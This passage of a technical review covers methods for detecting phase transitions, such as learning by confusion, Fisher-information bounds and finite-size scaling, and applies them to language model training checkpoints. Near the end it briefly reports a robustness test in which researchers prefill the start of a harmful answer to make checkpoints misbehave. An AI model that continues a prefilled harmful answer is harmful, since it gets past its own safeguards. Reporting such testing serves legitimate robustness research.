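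The stopping rule is harder to defend. They stopped training "when a clear W-shape is formed", so the expected result helped determine when the experiment ended. The rule also doesn't specify when to stop if the data contain no transition. The stopping point was especially important because they measured accuracy on the entire data set, including the training samples. A network that had memorised every sample would be perfectly accurate at every split, and the curve would be flat. Later studies measure accuracy on separate test data. Perera and colleagues, for example, held back 30% of their configurations, fixed the training at 20 epochs and repeated each measurement with ten random divisions of the data.

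Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues centred both quantum sweeps on the known transition. They say that without this knowledge they would have started with a wider range and narrowed it down, but they did not demonstrate this.

A later study of many-body localisation had less success. In *Many-body localization and delocalization in large quantum chains*, Doggen, Schindler and colleagues (2018) trained 100 networks from different starting points for each split. They found no consistent W shape, even for chains of 100 sites, but argue that their results still contain information about where the transition lies.

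### Missing peaks and unexpected ones

A V can mean that there is no transition or, as *Machine learning for percolation utilizing auxiliary Ising variables* (2021) points out, that the difference between the phases is too hard for the network to learn. The Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which pairs of vortices separate, is an example. In *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition* (2017), a network trained on raw spin directions produced a V. When the researchers gave it a map of the vortices, a peak appeared, but at a temperature of about 1 instead of 0.89. As with PCA, getting this peak depended on knowing about vortices.

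A W-shaped curve doesn't prove that there is a phase transition. *Fluctuation based interpretable analysis scheme for quantum many-body snapshots* (Schlömer and Bohrdt, 2023) found one for the two-dimensional Heisenberg magnet, which has no phase transition at any temperature above zero. The curve peaked at a temperature of about 0.8, in units of the coupling, between the maximum of the specific heat (about 0.6) and that of the magnetic susceptibility (about 0.9), so the network had detected a real but smooth change. This is useful for someone looking for structural changes in general, but the curve alone would not have shown which kind of change it was.

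Schlömer and Bohrdt could explain their peak because they had designed the network to compute correlations between nearby spins. They penalized its use of each kind of correlation and found that it relied on pairs of neighbours. *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks* (2018) suggests a check that works with an ordinary network. If the network bases its decision on some quantity, such as the magnetisation, a simple threshold on that quantity should produce nearly the same accuracy curve. This check can only test an explanation that someone has already proposed.

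### Several transitions in one sweep

When a sweep contains several transitions, a split inside a phase divides that phase into two pieces, and the error is the smaller piece's share of the sweep. Accuracy therefore returns to 1 at every transition and dips in between. At its deepest, the dip is half the phase's share of the sweep, so a phase that covers 2% of the sweep lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, which noise could easily hide.

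Perera and colleagues used this method to study a simulated chain of 100 magnetic beads, with energy as the control parameter. They collected about 500,000 configurations for each strength of attraction between the beads. At the weaker attraction they report, the curve had two peaks. The peak at an energy of about −900 marks where open chains close into loops, as earlier work had shown. The peak at about −1050 marks where the loops collapse into compact coils, in a low-temperature region that nobody had explored. The peaks stayed in the same places when they repeated the procedure on two shorter energy ranges, each containing one transition.

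At the stronger attraction, a third peak appeared at an energy of about −1040, between two kinds of coil that look very similar. It too remained when the range was shortened. Conventional measures of the chain's size and helical shape showed only faint features at this energy. This is close to what one would want from a search for unexpected change, because the detector indicated where to look and people then examined the configurations. The researchers speculate that the coils gain extra loops there.

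With two control parameters, one can scan the phase diagram line by line. Zvyagintseva, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning of phase transitions in nonlinear polariton lattices*, did this for a simulated grid of coupled light-matter condensates. They first sketched candidate phases by eye on a two-dimensional plot of the data, then merged candidates if no W appeared between them. Six phases remained, and two of the patterns they had named, "glassy" and "wave", were no longer separate phases. The test helps correct a tendency to see too many clusters, but it treats a V as evidence that two phases are the same.

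### Equal classes and local windows

The high accuracy at the ends of a W comes entirely from unequal class sizes. In *Fast Detection of Phase Transitions with Multi-Task Learning-by-Confusion*, Arnold, Schäfer and Lörch (2023) removed this effect by weighting the two classes equally in both training and the error rate. In the example with a transition at 4, the balanced accuracy is 1 at the transition and falls steadily to 0.8 at the lower end and 0.7 at the upper end. If the data have no structure, it is 0.5 everywhere.

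They also reduced the computation the method needs by training a single network with one output per split, instead of a separate classifier for every split as in the original version. They tried it on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, prompted for the "technology of the year" for every year from 1900 to 2049. The error rate had marked minima between 1929 and 1930, in the 1990s, and between 2021 and 2022. The last may reflect the end of the generator's training data. They offer no explanation for the others, and there was no theory to check the minima against.

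A local window ignores distant samples entirely. *Machine learning phase transitions* (Arnold, Lörch and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each split separates only the l nearest sampled points on either side. The indicator is 1 − 2p, where p is the balanced error rate, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. In the same example with windows of width 1, a split at 2 has the same phase on both sides, so the indicator is 0. At 3.5, half of the upper window still belongs to the lower phase, so the network gets that half wrong and the indicator is 0.5. At 4, where the phase changes, each window contains a single phase and the indicator is 1.

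The curve is now a single peak, which makes several transitions easier to separate. A transition near one end of the sweep is as visible as any other if the windows fit. However, each classifier has fewer samples to learn from. Someone must also choose the window width, and a change that takes much longer than the window will produce only a weak signal at each split.

### Coexisting phases and steep trends

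At a first-order transition, such as boiling, two phases can coexist. *The Learning by Confusion approach to identification of discontinuous phase transitions* (Richter–Laskowska, Kurpas and Maśka, 2023) estimates how this affects accuracy, using a simple model in which the share of the new phase grows linearly over a range Δ. Even the correct split then mislabels as much data as a stretch of the sweep of length Δ/4 contains. If the phases coexist from 3 to 5 on the 0–10 sweep, the accuracy with the split at 4 is 0.95 instead of 1, and the peak has a flat top.

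Two of the three physical models they tested behaved roughly this way. In the third, the Falicov–Kimball model, which describes electrons moving among fixed ions, the peak became a plateau that extended from the transition to lower temperatures. This plateau was much wider than the region of coexistence and widened as the system grew, so the transition temperature was ambiguous.

A trend within a single phase caused the plateau. At low temperatures the ions form a checkerboard, and the number of defects in it rose so steeply with temperature that a network could distinguish configurations only 0.005 temperature units apart. This made many different splits easy to learn. Steady drift between a model's checkpoints could produce the same plateau.

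### Predicting the control parameter

Regression needs no trial splits. In *Divergence of predictive model output as indication of phase transitions*, Schäfer and Lörch (2018) trained a network to predict the control parameter by minimising the squared error. If samples within a phase are indistinguishable, the best prediction is that phase's average parameter value. In the same 0–10 example, the network predicts 2 for every sample below 4 and 7 for every sample above it. The deviation (predicted value minus true value) falls from +2 to −2 across the lower phase, jumps to +3 at the transition, and then falls to −3 across the upper phase. The transition therefore appears as a peak in the deviation's rate of change.

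This method needs only one training task and extends to several control parameters, where the divergence of the deviations replaces the rate of change. On Ising grids of 512 by 512 spins, Schäfer and Lörch varied the ratio of coupling to temperature, J/T, and found a clear peak near the exact transition value of 0.44 after two epochs. After 60 epochs, the network could also estimate the ratio within a phase. The main peak shrank, and a second one appeared near 1, where the magnetisation approaches its maximum but there is no transition. Better predictions had made the result harder to interpret, and the researchers call each peak an "indicator, but not a proof".

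Arnold, Lörch and colleagues divide the slope of the average prediction by the spread of the predictions, so a given slope counts for more when the predictions are consistent. They also prove that this indicator and the local-window indicator, suitably scaled, are both lower bounds on the square root of the Fisher information. This matters when researchers compare several detectors, as Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) did in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*. They applied several methods to experimental images of atom arrays and adopted the most common transition point. Such comparisons can expose a badly trained network, but detectors that approximate the same quantity do not provide independent evidence.

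## What do these detectors measure, and when do they point to the wrong place?

Learning by confusion, its local-window version and regression all depend on how easily a network can distinguish samples from different parts of a sweep. In *Machine learning phase transitions*, Arnold and colleagues identified the statistical quantities behind this. Their result explains why the methods work without an order parameter and why the methods' output can peak where there is no transition.

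### The best possible classifier

Let P and Q be the probability distributions of the samples on the two sides of a split. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over every possible sample x. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no sample can occur on both sides.

Now suppose that a classifier receives one sample, equally likely to come from either side, and must say which side it came from. The best strategy is to choose the side on which that sample is more probable. This fails when the sample came from the other side, so each x contributes ½ min(P(x), Q(x)) to the error rate. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, and each distribution adds up to 1, so the total is

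p = ½ Σ min(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ (1 − TV(P, Q)).

The local-window indicator, 1 − 2p, is therefore equal to the total variation distance when the classifier is the best possible one.

Suppose there are only three possible samples, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 below the split and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 above it. The total variation distance is ½ (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. The best classifier is wrong 30% of the time, which also gives an indicator of 0.4. A trained network can't do better than this classifier. A low indicator can therefore mean that the distributions are similar or that the network is poor, but an indicator on fresh test data that is too high to be sampling noise shows that the distributions differ.

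*Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors* (Arnold and Schäfer, 2022) used formulas of this kind to calculate the ideal curves directly from the probabilities, without training a network. Unlike PCA or diffusion maps, the formulas ignore how similar two samples are. This is a problem when the samples are so varied that none appears twice, because the estimated distributions then don't overlap, so the ideal classifier is perfect at every split and the confusion curve is flat. Real networks partly avoid this because they tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

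### Small steps and the Fisher information

When the two sides of the split are very close together, the total variation distance depends on how fast the distribution is changing. The Fisher information measures this rate. For a control parameter γ, it is

F(γ) = Σ P(x|γ) [∂ ln P(x|γ)/∂γ]².

If the samples follow a bell curve of fixed width whose centre moves as γ changes, √F is the number of standard deviations the centre moves per unit of γ.

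For a small step δ, the total variation distance is approximately ½δ times the average size of ∂ ln P/∂γ. An average size can never exceed the corresponding root mean square, which in this case is √F, so

TV ≤ ½ √F δ.

For the moving bell curve, the distance is about 0.40 √F δ, so the bound is fairly tight. On 60-by-60 Ising grids, Arnold and colleagues found that the ideal classification and regression indicators had the same general shape as √F and peaked at the same temperature.

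Choosing another smooth measure of distance would make little difference at this scale. For neighbouring distributions, common alternatives such as the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences reduce to a constant times the Fisher information times the squared step. The choice matters more when the distributions are far apart.

### What a summary can hide

Researchers rarely give a classifier everything they could record. By the data-processing inequality, converting each sample x into a summary y can never increase the total variation distance between two distributions. Anyone who has x can compute y, so the best classifier for x is at least as good as the best classifier for y.

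In the three-sample example, a summary that merges the first and third samples gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 on both sides of the split. The distance falls from 0.4 to 0, so no classifier using this summary could detect the change. A summary that merges the first two samples keeps the distance at 0.4.

The probability of an Ising configuration at a given temperature depends only on its energy, so the ideal classifier needs only the energy. A detector can therefore succeed without learning the order parameter, which in this case is the magnetisation. In *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, the accuracy of a network trained on Ising configurations closely followed that of an energy threshold across the temperature range. Above the transition, the energy was more informative than the magnetisation, which changes little there.

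The inequality limits the height of the curve at each split, but not its shape, and discarding information can make the curve easier to read. For the XY model, confusion gave a middle peak on vortex maps but not on raw spin directions. *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition* reports that on the largest grid, 64 by 64, accuracy on the raw directions exceeded 98.5% for every split below the transition temperature. The network could probably use the magnetisation of finite samples, which made all these splits easy. Vortex maps leave out the magnetisation, so those splits became harder to learn and a peak appeared.

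### Rapid change away from a transition

For a temperature sweep, the Fisher information is proportional to the heat capacity, which measures how quickly the energy changes with temperature. In the Ising model, the heat capacity diverges at the transition as the grid grows, so the detectors peak in the right place.

Physicists classify phase transitions by which derivative of the free energy, the function that determines a system's thermal properties, is singular. The Fisher information is related to second derivatives, so detectors based on it respond to singularities in the first or second derivative. At the Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, all the derivatives remain finite, so these detectors have no such singularity to respond to. The heat capacity is smooth there and peaks at a higher temperature, where most of the vortex pairs separate.

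Arnold and Schäfer calculated the ideal confusion curve for the XY model on a 60-by-60 grid. It peaked where the heat capacity does, at about the same wrong temperature as the trained network's curve for vortex maps, so neither better training nor a larger network would correct the error. Vortex maps don't correct it either, because the density of vortices also rises fastest near the heat-capacity peak. Physicists can locate the transition by measuring how strongly the system resists a twist at its boundaries, but they need to know that this is the relevant property.

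A detector can also peak in a system that has no transition, as happened with the Heisenberg magnet. In *Exploring neural network training strategies to determine phase transitions*, Corte, Acevedo and colleagues (2020) studied frustrated magnets, in which the spins cannot satisfy all their interactions at once. On a square lattice, learning by confusion correctly found the change from checkerboard order to stripes, which occurs when the coupling between second neighbours is half that between nearest neighbours. But Corte and colleagues warn that the method can also detect changes in patterns unrelated to a physical transition, and they recommend checking its results against other methods or prior knowledge.

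Their triangular lattice example shows why, although it used ordinary supervised learning. This magnet is disordered at every temperature above zero, but its heat capacity has a maximum, below which short-range correlations develop. They trained a network on low and high temperatures, leaving out a window around the maximum, and its classification switched near the maximum. The position of the window probably contributed to this result. The network still separated the data cleanly into two classes, although the system has only one phase.

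The Kosterlitz–Thouless case is more worrying for someone monitoring a neural network, because the detector peaks away from where the system reorganises.

### Where the confusion peak falls

The bound for small steps applies to local windows. The original version of learning by confusion is harder to analyse because each class contains every sample on one side of the split, so the classifier depends on the whole sweep. Issa and Scalettar worked out what determines the peak in this original version.

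When the split moves up slightly, the samples at the split move from the upper class to the lower one. The best classifier becomes right about those it assigns to the lower class and wrong about those it assigns to the upper class. Accuracy therefore rises if it assigns most of these samples to the lower class and falls if it assigns most of them to the upper class. At the peak, it must assign exactly half to each.

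This balance condition holds exactly for any data and any spacing of the samples if the classifier is the best possible one. On a 32-by-32 Ising grid, the share assigned to the upper class was 46% at a split below the peak, 50% at the peak and 57% at a split above it. A trained network's accuracy peaked at the same split and was within 0.005 of the ideal there. The condition also holds at the bottom of each dip in a smooth W-shaped curve, so it identifies turning points in general.

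To connect the peak with the Fisher information, Issa and Scalettar write the error as

E = c/√F,

where E is the error rate multiplied by the length of the sweep. The quantity 1/√F is roughly how far one must move along the sweep to shift the distribution by one standard deviation. Samples closer to the split than this are hard to classify, so the error is small where F is large. The factor c depends on the shape of the distributions. It is about 0.80 for bell curves and 0.69 for an idealised first-order transition between two sharply defined phases.

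If c were constant, the confusion peak would coincide exactly with the maximum of F, but in practice c varies slightly. Issa and Scalettar tested six kinds of sweep in four lattice models, covering both continuous and first-order transitions, and the two peaks were never further apart than about 2.6% of the Fisher peak's width. But all of these systems were in equilibrium, and it is not yet known whether the version with equally weighted classes behaves the same way.

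### One system, three answers

The Fisher information depends on the variable used to describe the sweep. Changing the variable multiplies F by the square of the conversion rate between the old and new variables. If C is the heat capacity and Boltzmann's constant is 1, the results for a temperature sweep are:

| Samples evenly spaced in | Fisher information | Position of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| T | F_T = C/T² | below the heat-capacity maximum |
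| ln T | F_lnT = C | at the heat-capacity maximum |
| β = 1/T | F_β = CT² | above the heat-capacity maximum |

The confusion peak moves with the Fisher maximum. For the Ising model at L = 32, the peak's distance from the true critical temperature differed by a factor of two across the three grids. With even spacing in T, the distance was small and nearly constant because the factor 1/T² happened to cancel much of the usual finite-size shift. A physicist who used only this spacing could mistakenly conclude that the method had almost no finite-size error.

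In the Ising model, the disagreement disappears as the grid grows, because the Fisher peak becomes so narrow that a smooth factor such as 1/T² barely moves it. A crossover's peak stays broad, so the three answers would differ even in an infinitely large system. A training run also has just one size, so a broad peak may fall at different points depending on whether we measure progress in steps or in the logarithm of steps.

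### Comparing systems of different sizes

Because these detectors respond to both transitions and crossovers, physicists need another test to distinguish them. Their main one is finite-size scaling, which repeats the measurement on systems of several sizes. At an ordinary continuous transition, the peak narrows as the system grows and its position converges in a predictable way:

x(L) = x_c + aL^(−y),

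where x_c is the true critical point, a is a constant and y depends on the type of transition. A crossover stays rounded at every size.

Detector outputs can follow these laws. The Baxter–Wu model, in which spins interact in groups of three, has y = 3/2, so a system ten times as wide should have a peak about 32 times narrower. *Finite-size analysis in neural network classification of critical phenomena* (2023) measured the width of a peak in a network's output and found scaling consistent with this value. Issa and Scalettar found that the position of the confusion peak in the same model follows the same exponent.

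The test can also expose false peaks. Arnold and Schäfer calculated the ideal regression indicator for the Ising model and found a small peak at the critical temperature and a larger one at a lower temperature. The larger peak marks where the probability of finding the system in its lowest-energy state changes fastest. It moves towards zero temperature as the grid grows, while the smaller peak stays in place. Schäfer and Lörch saw the misleading second peak after long training because their network was approaching the ideal solution. Small or briefly trained networks could not reach that solution, so they gave only the correct peak.

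Ising gauge theory, a model in which groups of four spins interact, has a crossover but no transition above zero temperature. The crossover temperature is proportional to 1/ln(2L²), where L is the side length of the lattice, so increasing L from 10 to 100 lowers it only by a factor of about 1.9. Someone who compared two similar sizes could easily mistake the crossover for a transition at a fixed temperature.

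*Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition* reports that, for the XY model, the W became broader and shallower on larger grids, and its peak stayed above the transition temperature. This finite-size scaling is a good reason to doubt the peak, but it doesn't give the correct temperature.

### What could play the role of size in a neural network?

A neural network has no obvious equivalent of L. Width, depth and the number of parameters are natural candidates, but changing any of them changes the model. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the choice affects the result even in small networks. With the width fixed at five neurons, the transitions were sharp and stayed near the same threshold as the input dimension increased, but the threshold moved when the width grew in proportion to the dimension.

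Sampling longer texts from a language model would not be enough either. More independent samples make any two different checkpoints easier to tell apart, even when there is no transition between them.

The closest equivalent so far keeps the network fixed and enlarges the task. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on addition modulo a prime p and used p as the size. Their control parameter was the fraction of all possible sums in the training data. As an order parameter, they compared the variance in the five largest principal components of the network's internal representations with the variance in the rest. They measured it at the end of training, in 50 runs for each combination of p and training fraction.

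The change became steeper as p increased. They then calculated a version of the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets denote averages over runs. Physicists use this ratio because its curves for different system sizes cross near the critical point. Bi and colleagues found crossings at a training fraction of about 0.39 in a broad sweep and 0.42 in a finer sweep with larger primes.

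They also examined how much the order parameter varied between runs. The peak of this variation should keep growing with size at a true transition and level off at a crossover. A growing curve fitted better than a levelling one in both sweeps, by 11.4 and 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing fits. Differences of this size normally count as strong evidence. However, they tested only one formula for levelling off, and the primes in the finer sweep ranged only from 149 to 397. The results also didn't settle whether the transition is continuous or first-order, and the network's fixed width could become the limiting factor at much larger p.

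This is the best available example of a finite-size test for grokking, but it examines how the finished network depends on the amount of training data. Someone monitoring training would instead ask whether a sudden change during one run is a transition. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its Binder curves for weight matrices of different sizes cross at a single value, but the control parameter is the size of the training steps, not the time spent training.

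In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training time as the control parameter. They trained 30 copies of a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, each with different starting weights and training examples, and treated the variation between runs as a substitute for thermal fluctuations. The variation in total squared weight peaked at epoch 118, but average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. They centred their analysis on epoch 145 because they regard grokking as a matter of generalisation.

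They also tried to imitate a change of size within a single network. They arranged its 500 neurons in a line so that strongly interacting neurons were close together, then merged neighbouring pairs into 250 blocks. This is a step of the renormalisation group, which physicists use to study how a system looks at larger scales. Scaling exponents calculated from the merged network agreed with direct measurements to within 1–10%. But neurons have no natural positions, and the nearest pairs interacted only 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant ones. Merging neighbours has a much clearer physical meaning in the standard Ising model, where only neighbouring spins interact.

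## Can a change be found from a model's outputs alone?

Physicists usually have to train a classifier to compare samples from two parts of a sweep, because they don't know the exact probability of each sample. Language models don't need this classifier, because anyone who has a checkpoint can use its next-token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce a given text. Arnold and colleagues used these probabilities in 2024 to apply the physics method to language models.

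### A score for two stretches of training

The method places a trial point between two saved checkpoints and compares the L checkpoints before it with the L checkpoints after it. Averaging the output distributions on each side gives P_left and P_right. Each of the 2L checkpoints then generates texts in response to a prompt. The probability of a text x is the product of its next-token probabilities, and any checkpoint can calculate this for a text that another checkpoint wrote. If both sides are equally likely beforehand, the probability that x came from the left is

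P(left | x) = P_left(x) / (P_left(x) + P_right(x)).

This is what the best possible classifier would compute. The score that Arnold and colleagues mainly use, the linear dissimilarity, is the average of 2p − 1 over all the texts, where p is the probability that this classifier gives to the side a text really came from. Written as a sum over all possible texts, it is

D = ½ Σ (P_left(x) − P_right(x))² / (P_left(x) + P_right(x)).

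The linear dissimilarity is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. It never exceeds the total variation distance. In the earlier example with three possible samples, the total variation distance was 0.4 and the linear dissimilarity is 0.23. Arnold and colleagues prefer the linear dissimilarity because estimates of it vary less from one batch of texts to the next.

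Checkpoints' output distributions can be compared even though generated texts are often unique, because each checkpoint can calculate how probable the other checkpoints' texts are. Estimating the distributions by counting samples would not work, because many texts would appear only once.

The window length L sets the time scale. With L = 1 and closely spaced checkpoints, the score is proportional to the Fisher information, so a peak indicates rapid change, which may not be a transition.

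### Peaks with known causes

Arnold and colleagues first tried the score on finished models, using a number in the prompt as the control parameter. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model trained to follow instructions, the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" and replaced T with different integers. For each integer they generated 10,280 answers of 10 tokens. The score peaked clearly at 42 and was fairly flat elsewhere. The total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence also peaked at 42.

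A chat-trained version of Llama 3 (2024) also showed the peak. The base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, which had no instruction training, did not, and neither did the Pythia models. Arnold and colleagues suggest that these models can't order integers. But a flat curve shows only that the responses to this prompt didn't depend much on whether the number was above or below 42, and a base model may not treat the prompt as a question to answer.

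When the prompt was just the integer, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues traced this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers in a range below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two. Llama and Mistral didn't have this peak, and their tokenizers split numbers by rules that ignore how common each number is. The base Llama model and the Mistral models had a smaller peak around 2023 or 2024, possibly because their training data ended around then.

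The output really does change at 2021, so the tokenizer peak is not a statistical false alarm, but it is uninteresting to someone looking for a reorganisation of the model. The score alone does not distinguish it from the peak at 42. Arnold and colleagues could explain the tokenizer peak only by examining the tokenizer and comparing several families of models.

### The training history of Pythia

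For the training study, Arnold and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart (they call the steps epochs). *Pythia*, the paper that introduced these 2023 models, lists 154 public checkpoints for each. The researchers used 27 prompts. Twenty were passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that stood in for Pythia's training data. The other seven were an empty prompt, "0", "1", "I", "You", "?" and "!". For every prompt, the researchers generated 1,536 continuations of 10 tokens from each checkpoint.

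They also applied the score to the weights. They sorted each layer's attention weights into a histogram with 10,000 bins and treated it as a probability distribution. They did this to follow up Conjecture's *basic facts about language models during training*, which had reported a rapid change in the shape of Pythia's weight distributions.

With L = 6, the weight histograms changed quickly around step 20,000 in layer 5, 40,000 in layer 3, and 50,000 and 80,000 in layer 4. For both the web passages and the short prompts, the output score had a large peak at the start of training, when a model learns fastest, and another near step 80,000. Arnold and colleagues write that the later peak is "potentially related" to the change in layer 4.

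This match is weak evidence of a link. At L = 6, even an instantaneous change gives a peak about 12,000 steps wide, so the four weight peaks together cover roughly a third of the run. An output peak at a random step would have a fair chance of falling near one of them.

The three isolated checkpoints that cause sharp peaks at L = 1 are near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. All three are near steps where the weights changed, which is harder to attribute to chance. This may be because the weights saved at those steps were unusual, in which case both scores would respond to the same few checkpoints. Arnold and colleagues leave the question open.

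A longer window reduces an outlier's effect on the score but doesn't remove it. Suppose neighbouring checkpoints all produce identical texts, except for one whose texts have nothing in common with the others. The score is 1/(2L − 1) at every trial point whose windows include the outlier, which is 1 for L = 1 but only 0.09 at each of 12 trial points for L = 6. One of the outliers is near step 80,000, so it would be worth recalculating the broad output peak there without that checkpoint before treating the peak as a lasting change.

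This comparison can also hide changes at the start of training. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps from step 0 and six on each side, the first trial point falls after step 5,000, and everything before it is averaged into one side. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions of small Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The models hardly changed in similarity until about step 16, became much more alike until step 256 as they learned overall word frequencies, and then diverged sharply until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the larger ones slowly became more alike again. The loss fell throughout all four phases. The first three were over by about step 2,000, which is only the second checkpoint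 after step 0.

### The prompts as a hidden metric

Unlike a benchmark, the output score needs no rule for marking answers, but somebody still has to choose the prompts, and that choice can affect which changes are found. With the Pythia models, the question about 42 revealed no change in behaviour, while the bare number revealed one at 2021. In the training study, too, some peaks appeared at different steps for different prompts. The result describes the first 10 tokens after 27 prompts, most of which were ordinary web text or a single character.

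One objection is that training on almost anything alters all of a model's weights, so even the response to an irrelevant prompt should change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this. It describes a test for detecting when companies that sell access to language models change them without notice. The test sends the prompt "x", requests a single token, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages 10 responses from each of two dates and checks whether the difference between the averages is larger than random reshuffling of the responses would produce.

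Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data), but all the methods they compared had difficulty detecting LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two more elaborate methods that were less accurate overall.

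But this works because a deployed model is supposed to stay the same, so any systematic difference is worth reporting. During training, every step changes the weights, so a test has to detect whether a change is unusual. A narrow reorganisation might change the response to "x" no more than a thousand ordinary steps would. Chauvin and colleagues also don't try to identify what caused a difference, which is reasonable for their purpose, but the cause is what someone studying training most needs to know.

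The alternative is to use many prompts on many topics, which Arnold and colleagues suggest automating. At their settings, 27 prompts and about 143 checkpoints already require some 6 million short texts. They estimate that calculating the probabilities takes about 2L times as long as generating the texts, or 12 times for L = 6. With 10,000 prompts, the method would need about 2.2 billion texts, or 22 billion generated tokens, and calculating the probabilities would take as long as generating another 260 billion. Using fewer samples per prompt would reduce the computation but make each curve noisier.

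The results would also be harder to interpret. A complete change on one prompt in 27 raises the average score by 0.04, but a complete change on one in 10,000 raises it by only 0.0001. The average is then useless, and someone has to examine each prompt's curve separately, which means checking about 1.3 million combinations of prompt and trial point. Even if noise crossed the threshold only once in a thousand cases, it would cause around 1,300 false alarms.

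### Scoring a fixed set of texts

Scoring existing texts takes much less computation than generating new ones. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 passages of about 1,000 bytes each from the Pile, a large text collection close to Pythia's training data. They recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint assigned to each passage. Their estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two checkpoints is half the variance, across passages, of the change in log-probability. If every passage became more probable by the same factor, the estimate would be zero, so it measures how unevenly the predictions changed. Scoring a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint took about 10 minutes on one graphics card, so scoring a run with 143 checkpoints would take about a day.

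They applied this to five sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The outputs of neighbouring checkpoints differed greatly during the first 1,430 steps, while the learning rate was still rising. After step 10,000, the divergence stayed within a narrow range at every size. Late in training, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the divergence between outputs grew as about the 0.2 power of that number. Over a period ten times as long, the squared distance therefore grows about tenfold and the divergence by a factor of only about 1.6. This makes outputs a steadier baseline than weights for noticing unusual changes.

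The smoothness partly reflects how Kishino and colleagues prepared the data. They assumed that the divergence between neighbouring checkpoints changes continuously, and removed data that violated this assumption. They removed one checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model, at step 116,000, because its weights were abnormally far from those of its neighbours. They suspect that it was saved incorrectly. Damaged files are useful to catch, and they will cause some alarms. Kishino and colleagues also removed the 300 passages whose log-probability had jumped most between any two neighbouring checkpoints. They had a reason to do this, since the worst passage was a meaningless repeated string of characters. But this filter would also remove evidence of a sudden change that affected only a few passages, so a search for unexpected changes ought to examine those 300 passages first.

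The choice of texts within one source seems to matter little. When Kishino and colleagues drew a new random sample of 10,000 passages from the Pile, the divergences between pairs of checkpoints correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. They did not test texts from other domains.

They also compared several kinds of change on one scale, which shows that a large divergence can be unimportant. Storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision, a routine way to save memory, gave a median divergence of 0.44 bits per byte across 50 popular models. For Pythia, 1,000 training steps in the last part of training gave a divergence of 0.011 bits per byte.

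### Newer models and changes that come and go

Most of this work still relies on Pythia. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the suite, giving 10 random seeds at each of five model sizes. These runs could be used to check the peaks that Arnold and colleagues found, since a peak caused by a damaged file or an accident of one run should not recur at the same step with other seeds.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied two newer model families with public checkpoints, OLMo 3 and Apertus, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. One of their tests gives the model a list of sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the pattern. The model can either continue the count or do the arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model answered 81% of these questions correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7%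 after 2.21 trillion. Performance on ten common datasets was stable during training.

Wen and colleagues found such swings in many of their tests and ruled out some simple explanations. The swings remained when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. One further training step barely changed a checkpoint's behaviour, so the checkpoints were not highly sensitive to small updates. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. Wen and colleagues conjecture that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that which kind prevails depends on recent training data.

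These results make it harder to dismiss an isolated outlier. A checkpoint that differs from both its neighbours may still be a working model that behaves differently, even though, as Arnold and colleagues reasonably say, it doesn't mark a transition between two lasting phases. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick one strong and one weak OLMo 3 checkpoint, gave both the same further training, and then tried to make them misbehave by writing the beginning of a harmful answer for them. The stronger checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the weaker one 21%. A developer choosing which checkpoint to build on would want to know about that difference, which a long window would tend to average away.

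However, Wen and colleagues found the swings using tests that they had each designed to distinguish a shallow pattern from a general rule, not through a blind search. Results often differed even between similar tests. Across checkpoints, performance on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43. This suggests that a detector with a few generic prompts would miss many of these changes.

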